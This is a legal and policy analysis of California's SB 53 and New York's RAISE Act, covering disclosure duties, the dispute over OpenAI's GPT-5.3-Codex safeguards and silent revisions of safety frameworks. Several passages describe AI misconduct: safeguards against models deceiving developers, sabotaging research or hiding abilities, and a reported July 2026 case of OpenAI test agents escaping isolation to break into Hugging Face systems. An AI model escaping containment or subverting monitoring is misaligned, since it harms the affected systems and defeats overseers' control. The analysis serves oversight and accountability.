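A large frontier developer can't stay silent in this way. It has to publish a framework on ten topics and, at each release, summarize the assessments it did under the framework and their results. These required disclosures can make it misleading to leave out other findings. Suppose a large developer runs an unofficial experiment outside its framework and discovers that a cheap method of fine-tuning turns its model into a capable assistant for making pathogens. The reporting rules may not require it to publish the experiment. But it must still publish the results of its official tests, and a summary that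 presented those results as reassuring would be misleading if it left out the experiment. It would be hard for a developer to lawfully do what the tobacco companies did, knowing one thing and publishing another, though it could still avoid the problem by never running the experiment.

The good-faith exception also gives a developer's lawyers less reason to delete details from a card, because an honest, reasonable mistake in those details does not violate subdivision (e). The size of this effect depends partly on who has to prove good faith.

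The evidence since January 2026 is thin, but it does not show that developers are generally disclosing less. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic disclosed several unflattering results that have little to do with catastrophic risk. The model did worse than Opus 5 in extended conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. When tested as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. OpenAI also published a system card for GPT-5.5. After reviewing the card in *GPT 5.5*, thezvi concluded that the model was unlikely to pose big new risks.

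These examples cannot show that SB 53 caused the disclosure, because both companies published system cards before the Act. Anthropic also supported the bill and has a commercial interest in its reputation for safety, so it is a poor guide to how a reluctant developer would behave. Better evidence would come from comparing every large developer's system cards before and after January 2026, looking at which tests they report, in how much detail, and how often they include unfavorable results.

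In a letter supporting the bill, which the committee reprinted, Anthropic warned that without a law, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If that is right, voluntary disclosure would have declined anyway, and a legal minimum is an improvement even if some companies treat it as a maximum. But the minimum protects only what the Act lists, so a developer that used to publish full test scores could lawfully replace them with short summaries.

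Developers probably have the most reason to be vague in the framework itself. The good-faith exception applies to statements under subdivision (e), and no similar exception covers a failure to comply with the framework. The exception may therefore protect a developer that misreports a test in good faith, but it does not protect one that misses a promised test by honest mistake. If a developer promises to run a four-week test before every release, a scheduling error can break that promise. A vaguer promise is safer for the developer but leaves much less to report.

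## The RAISE Act: the text passed in 2025 and the text that takes effect in 2027

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months before California's passed SB 53. That version of the RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047. By the end of March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul had signed a second bill that rewrote the first, mostly in SB 53's words. The rewrite removed a ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also made the truthfulness duty stricter about careless statements and weaker in some other respects.

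### Two bills, signed three months apart

A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but can't edit it. A governor who wants changes may agree with legislative leaders to sign the bill as passed and have the legislature change it through a second bill in the next session. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers had reportedly agreed to approve a number of her changes in January, as A&O Shearman noted in *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026).

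The amendment reached the legislature on January 6, 2026, and passed the second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, S. 8828, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one.

Read literally, the dates mean that the stricter first text was in force for about a week. It was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19, 2026, and a guide on the website Granted AI told companies to prepare for that date. The amendment that postponed the law to January 1, 2027, came eight days later.

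Guides from January 2026 can also mislead. *New York's RAISE Act*, by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq, tried to describe the law as it would stand after the amendment. But it combined the new revenue threshold with the first text's safety protocols and harm threshold (100 deaths or serious injuries), both of which the amendment replaced.

### What the replacement removed

The first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text contains no such ban.

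The amendment also dropped a duty to keep test records. The first text required a developer to record, where reasonably possible, the tests and results it used in its assessments, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The developer had to keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. The Attorney General could see the safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Like SB 53, the final text only requires a developer to retain the information it redacts from published documents.

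In the pathogen example, the first text would have required the developer to keep a record of what its testers did in those two weeks, and a reader could have seen from it that they never tried fine-tuning.

The two texts also cover different companies. The first covered anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The final text instead uses SB 53's revenue test. A startup with $300 million of computing costs and $80 million of revenue would have had every duty under the first text, but under the final one it has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer. Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

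### The two false-statement clauses

Under the first text, a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents it produced under the Act's main section. The final text has SB 53's two prohibitions and its good-faith exception.

| | Text signed in December 2025 | Text in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Large developers, by computing costs | Every frontier developer; large ones also for claims about their frameworks |
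| Statements covered | Those in or about documents produced under the Act | Those about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework |
| State of mind | The developer must know | No knowledge needed, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| Omissions | Expressly covered | Not mentioned |

The first clause covered statements in or regarding the safety protocol, the test records and the reports of safety incidents. Jones Walker summarized it as covering statements "in documents produced under the Act", which leaves out the words "or regarding". Because of those words, a chief executive who misdescribed the protocol on television could have violated the clause. But the first text did not require a transparency report, so a false claim in a system card might have been lawful unless the state could connect it to the protocol or the test records. The final clause,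 like SB 53's, covers a statement on the listed subjects wherever the developer makes it.

Dropping "knowingly" probably matters most. The first clause required the state to prove that the developer knew its statement was false or misleading, which is difficult when one person runs the tests and another talks to the press. The final clause, like SB 53's, requires no such proof. Its good-faith exception excuses little that the first clause prohibited, because a developer that knowingly lies isn't acting in good faith. Like SB 53, the final text doesn't say who must prove good faith.

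#### One statement under both texts

Suppose a large developer has published a plan that calls for fine-tuning tests before each release. The developer launches a model after two weeks of pathogen tests without fine-tuning, and the testers write in an internal memo that the results are inconclusive. The head of product, who hasn't read the memo, tells an interviewer, "We ran every test in our safety plan, and this model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon."

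Under the first text, the clause covers the claim about the plan, which is a statement regarding a required document. It may not cover the claim about biological weapons, which describes the model and mentions no document. For both claims, the state has to prove knowledge, and the speaker had none. The state could argue that the company knew because its testers did, but the clause does not specify whose knowledge counts. The developer would have a good chance of winning.

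The final text covers both claims, the first as a statement about compliance with the framework and the second as a statement about catastrophic risk. The state doesn't have to show that the speaker knew they were false. The developer's best defense is the good-faith exception. The head of product was honest, but it is hard to call such an absolute claim reasonable when she had not looked at the results, so the developer would probably lose.

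If she had read the memo and checked it against the plan, the claim about the plan would violate both texts. The state would still have an easier case under the final text, because it could rely on the claim about weapons without connecting that claim to a document.

The missing word "omissions" matters in a different situation. Suppose the company gives no interviews, and its published plan describes its tests accurately but doesn't disclose that staff have found they routinely miss abilities that fine-tuning brings out. Under the first text, the state could argue that the company knowingly made a materially misleading omission in a required document. Under the final text, the state has to identify a statement in the plan that the omission makes misleading, such as a claim that the tests reliably detect dangerous abilities. It will often find one, because the developer has to say a good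 deal about its testing. Removing the omission rule therefore probably weakens the state's position less than the wording suggests.

The first clause also covered some lies that the final one does not. The word "materially" came before "misleading" but not before "false", so a knowing falsehood on a minor point arguably counted. The clause also covered statements unrelated to catastrophic risk. For example, the protocol had to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, and a developer that knowingly named the wrong people would have violated the clause. Under the first text, the Attorney General could also have sought a penalty from the startup with $80 million of revenue, whereas the final text, like SB 53, reserves the civil penalty for large frontier developers.

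The amendment made the state's case easier in law, but it may have made the case harder to prove because it removed the duty to keep records. Whether a statement was reasonable depends on what the developer had tested, and those records would have preserved the evidence. If the head of product's company had deleted its test data and the memo, the state might struggle to show even that the statement was false.

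### Where New York goes further than California

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics. The final RAISE Act lists the same topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A one-line answer on outside testers might satisfy SB 53 but would be harder to defend in New York. A large developer will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording may set the level of detail for California too.

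The requirement covers only how a developer describes its method, so a developer can comply by describing a weak test at length. But the developer must also follow what it publishes. If a plan gives the number of weeks, the fine-tuning methods and the score that triggers extra safeguards, an outsider can tell when the developer has broken it. SB 53 gives developers a reason to be vague, and New York's wording limits how vague they can be, although nobody has yet decided how much detail is enough.

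The Act also creates a regulator, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Hochul proposed it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in her State of the State address on January 13, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). DIGIT receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, as OES does in California. Unlike OES, it also has a general power to make rules under the Act, and large frontier developers pay its costs in proportional shares.

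DIGIT may also pass reports to other government bodies, and the Act requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. If that worked, a state without a frontier AI law could learn what developers had told New York.

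#### The disclosure statement

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs. This sounds like a license, but the required contents have nothing to do with safety. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must identify:

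- the developer and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and its offices in New York;
- its major owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded one must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so a widely held company may have no one to list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

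A place on that list shows that a company has told the state who it is, not that DIGIT has examined its models or approved its framework. The Act provides no safety grounds for rejecting a statement. A company might violate the truthfulness duty if it advertised itself as "registered with New York State" to suggest that its models were safe, and readers took the phrase as a claim about catastrophic risk.

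A separate rule covers false information in the disclosure statement. It is stricter than either false-statement clause because it does not mention knowledge, materiality or good faith. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can impose $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to correct the information. A developer therefore has less room for error about its owners and addresses than about whether its model could help someone build a weapon, though the daily penalty adds up to only $365,000 a year.

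### Registration and rules in late 2026

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. The Act itself sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing statement, plus any unpaid share of DIGIT's costs. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

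Rulemaking had moved more slowly. A compliance guide from later that month, the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, cites guidance from the Department of Financial Services but no proposed or final regulation. Under the guidance, internal-use summaries are due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. If the first summaries cover the quarter that begins when the Act takes effect, developers must send them by April 30, 2027.

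On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University that will test AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The center could show that a released model fails a test its developer said it had passed. But it can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget reported in *New York will independently test AI models*, so it could not examine unreleased models or test records that developers chose not to publish.

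DIGIT could narrow this gap through rules, since the Act lets it adopt regulations to implement its provisions. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The Act's non-exhaustive examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. The office can probably impose such requirements, because the preceding sentence of the Act already grants the power to make rules and this one would otherwise have almost no purpose. A developer might still object that the power to "consider" a requirement is not the power to impose it.

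DIGIT could, for example, prescribe a standard form for the test summaries in transparency reports. Each developer might have to state how long its testers worked, which methods they used to bring out hidden abilities, and whether they fine-tuned the model. In the pathogen example, the developer would have to write "two weeks" and "no fine-tuning" next to its reassuring result. Readers could then judge the result, compare it with other developers' results, and see which tests were missing. The developer would not have to run those tests, but might do so to avoid embarrassment.

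A rule requiring developers to keep records detailed enough to replicate their tests would be easier to challenge, because keeping records is different from reporting or publishing them. DIGIT could defend the rule as necessary to implement the truthfulness duty, or it could instead require developers to send the records to the office. A developer could object to either approach on the grounds that the legislature included a duty to keep such records in the first text and then removed it.

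That answer would apply even more strongly to a rule that forbade release until DIGIT was satisfied with a model's safety. Such a rule would require a safety showing, which even the first text did not do. The legislature repealed the weaker ban on unreasonably risky deployment, so it probably did not intend DIGIT to use a power over reporting to impose a stronger restriction.

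## The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint: holding a developer to a framework it wrote

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the Act took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required at each. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of leaving out one of those safeguards. OpenAI replied that this model did not need it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on February 10, reported both positions.

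This dispute is about what OpenAI had promised, whether it kept the promise, and whether it described its conduct honestly, so it can be settled without deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

### The disputed clause

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the associated risk and "risk-specific safeguard guidelines" for each threshold a model can reach. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the guidelines require security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards address the risk that the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities while OpenAI's staff are using it.

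The requirement states no further condition, but the column on risk describes two dangers. Attackers might use the model to automate and scale up cyberattacks. The model might also get around controls on its activity, such as monitoring, and so weaken OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The sentence about the second danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

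OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) applied that phrase to the safeguard as well. OpenAI wrote that it had recently realized the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the "intended meaning" was that a High model needs these safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so on this reading the requirement did not apply.

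The table's structure supports OpenAI. Its heading labels the safeguards risk-specific, which suggests that each one addresses a risk in the neighboring column. Safeguards against misuse address the danger from attackers, and safeguards against misalignment address the danger from the model, which OpenAI described as arising together with long-range autonomy. If a model lacks that autonomy, the misalignment safeguards have no matching risk to reduce.

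The wording of the requirement favors the Midas Project. The entry begins with "Require" and already contains one condition, that the internal deployment be large-scale, so a drafter who wanted a second condition could easily have added it there. A separate rule in the framework requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in a tracked category. If the cybersecurity entry applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would largely repeat that rule. OpenAI could answer that the overlap shows a consistent policy of tying these safeguards to autonomy.

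The Midas Project's reading of the clause predates this dispute. In April 2025, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, though it qualified this with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

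The word "guidelines" in the heading might suggest that none of the entries binds OpenAI. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) are similarly skeptical of the whole document in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI did not argue in its reply to Fortune that the entries were non-binding, and that argument would have been awkward for a company that calls these safeguards required.

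### What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute is then about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the capability on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

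The other evidence in the card is mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 of 15 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model before release, found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model failed the hardest scenarios about evading defenses. It also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage cyber operations that the security company Irregular ran.

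The definitions of the two capabilities also overlap. A model can count as High in cybersecurity by automating complete cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, which comes close to long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. OpenAI could still deny long-range autonomy without contradicting itself, because the definition of long-range autonomy also requires the model to act without human direction and to deceive people successfully when an attack depends on deception.

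However, OpenAI treated its doubts about the two capabilities differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but applied the rating as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted this qualification when he posted that the model "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, OpenAI took the lack of a positive result as sufficient. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not definitively prove that the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

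That objection could have decided the matter if the law required a safety showing, because the developer would have had to prove that the model lacked the capability. In a suit for breaking the framework, the state would normally have to prove that the model had it. OpenAI's reading would therefore require the state to prove a capability that OpenAI says it cannot yet measure robustly.

The Midas Project's reading would make the state's case much simpler. OpenAI reported in the card that it had been monitoring its staff's use of models for five months. The monitoring examined activity after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that this did not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the clause applied, this description would be strong evidence that OpenAI had not met it. The state would still have to show that the internal deployment was large-scale,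 and the public release alone would not break this part of the framework.

### Breaking a framework and misdescribing it

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. An ambiguous clause affects these two duties differently.

The duty to comply has no good-faith exception. If the clause required misalignment safeguards that OpenAI did not have, an honest misreading would not automatically excuse the company. The Act does not tell courts how to interpret an unclear framework. In contract cases, courts can resolve any remaining ambiguity against the party that wrote the text. The reasons for doing so are strong here because OpenAI alone chose the words and, as the Midas Project argued, could have clarified them before releasing the model. Courts also hesitate to penalize anyone under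 an unclear rule, because people need fair warning of what the law demands, but that concern carries less weight when the defendant wrote the rule.

Another difficulty with OpenAI's appeal to its "intended meaning" is that, if a developer's private intention controlled, outsiders could not tell from a published framework what the developer had to do. Publication would then lose much of its purpose. A court would probably ask how a reasonable reader would understand the clause. It might also examine internal documents from before the dispute to see how OpenAI's staff had read it.

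The state would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53. The Midas Project and Nolan's article both treated it as such. The point is open to argument, because OpenAI wrote the document before SB 53 existed and later gave that legal role to another document.

The truthfulness duty covers several things OpenAI said. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* highlights this sentence. A reader who knew the table could take it to mean that every safeguard in the row was in place. The note about ambiguity, much later in the card, corrects that impression for anyone who reads that far.

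The note makes a claim about OpenAI's past intention, which would be false if OpenAI had originally meant the safeguards to apply to every High model and thought of the autonomy condition only after failing to apply them. If emails, drafts or minutes showed this, the good-faith exception would not apply because the statement was dishonest. Nolan reports no such evidence.

OpenAI also told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The truthfulness duty covers this statement, even though it appeared in a news story, because it is about compliance. The ambiguity helps OpenAI a great deal here. If the clause has two reasonable readings, a company that honestly relies on one of them has probably made a reasonable statement, even if a court later adopts the other. A court could therefore find that OpenAI was out of compliance but had not breached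 the truthfulness duty.

In the system card, OpenAI disclosed its doubts about the wording, its lack of good autonomy tests and the limits of its monitoring. These disclosures made it harder to argue that the card misled readers, but they also supplied most of the evidence for the claim that OpenAI had not followed its framework.

A representative of the California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws, but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale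 internal use.

### Changing the promise

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. In his summary, a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, communicates honestly about it and changes it as needed. A developer has 30 days to publish and justify a material modification to its plan, so OpenAI could apparently have added the autonomy condition on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex and explained the change weeks later. The complaint would then have been much weaker, even though the model and its safeguards would have been the same.

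OpenAI instead promised to make the condition more explicit in a future version. Whether that edit would need a published justification depends on the original dispute. The edit is a clarification if the clause always contained the condition, but otherwise it removes a safeguard from every High model without long-range autonomy. Such a removal looks like a material modification, though SB 53 does not define the term.

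In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader can learn about such changes from what developers publish. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with their changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements. Seven developers had issued at least two labeled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each was unchanged, strengthened, weakened, moved to another document, removed or new.

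Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firmly the developer was bound (for example, by replacing "will" with "may"), what the developer would disclose, or what had to follow from a result. Rewording a sentence without changing its force did not count. Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision, which existed for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four were revisions by xAI, which had published no such account.

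Those eight accounts covered 392 material changes. Under Zhu's strict test, a change is silent unless a reader of the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. That test found 252 silent changes, or 64 percent. Under the lenient test, an account only has to name the commitment or the group it belongs to, and 118 changes, or 30 percent, were silent. The counts differ because developers mentioned some changes only in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it had "sharpened" its capability levels when it announced a revision that removed the example of a doubling from a threshold for faster AI development.

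Across all twelve pairs, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75 percent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. If the 173 new commitments are included, weakening accounts for a little under half of all material changes, so the study does not show that frameworks became weaker overall. Under the strict test, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears under the lenient test, which suggests that developers usually mentioned the relevant topic but were less likely to say which direction the change went when they weakened a commitment.

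Half of the twelve pairs end with a version published after SB 53 took effect, including five of the eight pairs with an account. The strict rate was 60 percent for the earlier pairs and 67 percent for the later ones. The sample is too small to show whether the Act affected disclosure, but it does show that a legal duty to justify changes has not been enough to make most changes visible.

The main weakness of the study is its coding. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who designed the rules, settled the disputed cases. No other human coded the changes independently. The two models that served as second coders agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether a developer had announced them fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. In their sample of fifty, the models' codes gave strict rates of 52 and 55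 percent, compared with 58 percent from Zhu's. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent. The exact percentages are uncertain, but even by the lowest of these figures, about half the changes were hard to find.

The law requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks, but a developer can write a persuasive justification without listing what changed. Zhu's most direct recommendation is that developers also list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the text would provide most of this information. When Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but under the strict test, the company's prose accounts did not disclose two of them.

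In the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI tied deployment to a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The June 30, 2026 version replaced this threshold with a general judgment about whether risks were acceptable. Zhu counted 44 material changes in that revision, 24 of which weakened or removed a commitment, and found no public account of them. If xAI was a large frontier developer and the revision was material under SB 53, the law required it to publish a justification. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have published a justification somewhere Zhu did not look.

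### Which document binds?

A developer can also keep two documents, one for the law and one for its own policy. Anthropic did this before SB 53 took effect, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, while keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy. In the compliance framework, Anthropic commits to explaining material updates within 30 days, in terms that Zhu found to follow SB 53 almost word for word. The framework's timing and wording suggest that Anthropic expects California to hold it to this document.

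On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the previous version, it would pause training a sufficiently capable model until it had a specified level of security. Under the new one, it commits to delaying development only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. Anthropic announced the change and explained at length why it no longer wanted to bind itself alone.

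Other changes in the same revision were harder to find. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent under the strict test and 27 under the lenient one, although Anthropic's account was more than 14,000 words long. Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also gave a new schedule for risk reports without saying that it had removed the two-part rule for triggering tests, under which Claude Opus 4.1 had needed no new evaluations.

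If the compliance framework was the binding document, SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to justify any of this. The duty to publish a justification applies to the framework under the Act, and a company can change a separate voluntary policy whenever it likes. Anthropic could lawfully abandon a promise in that policy, but the truthfulness duty would still generally bar it from falsely claiming to have kept the promise.

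Anthropic has also revised its compliance framework. On March 2, 2026, a week after the policy rewrite, it changed the risk tiers in all four of the framework's categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". On June 8, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". This was probably the change to CB-2 that the blogger thezvi criticized as making the threshold harder to reach. The changelog gives a reason for each change but does not indicate whether the new standard is stricter or looser. Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its portal by the time Zhu collected them, so readers could no longer compare the texts there. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the modified framework but does not require it to keep the old one available.

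OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement after the Codex dispute. On May 28, 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. The company has continued to use the older document. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, discusses whether the company's next model, Astra, had reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold.

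The new document repeats the High threshold for cybersecurity almost word for word as "Tier 2", but neither its description of that tier nor its section on mitigations contains the disputed requirement. OpenAI says there that it implements "appropriate safety mitigations" and adjusts them to the model and its deployment. A future complaint that OpenAI had left out the misalignment safeguards would therefore have to show either that this general standard required them or that the Preparedness Framework also counts as part of the framework under the Act. OpenAI gives the second argument some support by writing that the two documents together describe its practices.

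A company may have reasons other than avoiding the law for keeping two documents. If it faces penalties for every broken promise, it may stop making ambitious ones, and a separate policy lets it experiment with commitments it is not sure it can keep. But outsiders then have to check which document contains a safeguard before they can say what the law requires.

The new OpenAI framework also contains a promise that could help an investigator. OpenAI writes that it documents its justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. SB 53 does not require such a record, but it does require OpenAI to follow its own framework, so a missing justification could be a violation even if the model caused no harm. This is as close as the Act comes to a safety showing, though OpenAI sets the standard of acceptability and can remove the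 promise in a later version.

### How much the frameworks promise

The duty to comply is only as useful as the commitments it enforces. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed these commitments in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

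Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Low scores do not prove the companies manage risk badly. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a framework contained a commitment, which is weak evidence of the commitment's quality or of whether the company follows it. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. They took their ideal from an earlier proposal that several of them had helped write, and other experts might weigh the criteria differently. To test whether better frameworks were feasible, they combined the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion.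 A company that adopted all of these practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the gap therefore comes from practices that at least one competitor had already promised to follow.

The scores are also becoming outdated. By September 2026, six of the twelve companies had published new versions of their frameworks, according to Zhu's records. But the problem Stelling and colleagues found with discretionary language remains relevant. Many companies said they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". An outsider can rarely show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation against OpenAI because the Preparedness Framework named a threshold, a safeguard and the kind of deployment that required it.

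A vague commitment still carries some risk for the developer. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards and a model causes a disaster, the state could argue that the safeguards were plainly not appropriate, so the developer broke its own framework. A court that accepted this argument would be judging the quality of the safeguards, much as it would have under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. The developer would answer that it had promised to use its own judgment and had done so. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework under SB 53 remains legally unclear.

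## The 2026 AI agent intrusions: which incidents must be reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model set up to take many actions in a row without a person directing each one. Three weeks later, a California official told legislators that OpenAI had not been required to report the intrusion under SB 53.

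A developer can avoid many awkward disclosures by claiming little about its models, but it must still report any event that meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident. How much the state learns therefore depends largely on how broad that definition is.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which New York copied, covers four kinds of event:

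- weight theft: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- deception: a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

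Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. By September 2025, legislators had narrowed some of SB 53's categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If a thief copied the weights of a developer's most capable model, the developer would now have to tell the state only if somebody was injured as a result.

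One injured person is enough to meet the harm requirement in the weight theft and loss of control categories, but stolen data and lost money do not count as bodily injuries, however large the amounts. A developer that loses control of a model must therefore report it if one person breaks an arm as a result. If the model instead exposes a million people's medical records and nobody is hurt, the developer must report it only if the deception or catastrophic harm category applies.

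### Deadlines and contents

New York's rules, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, set a shorter deadline than California's.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | OES | DIGIT |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
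| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule DIGIT agrees to |
| Annual report by the state | From 2027 | From 2028 |

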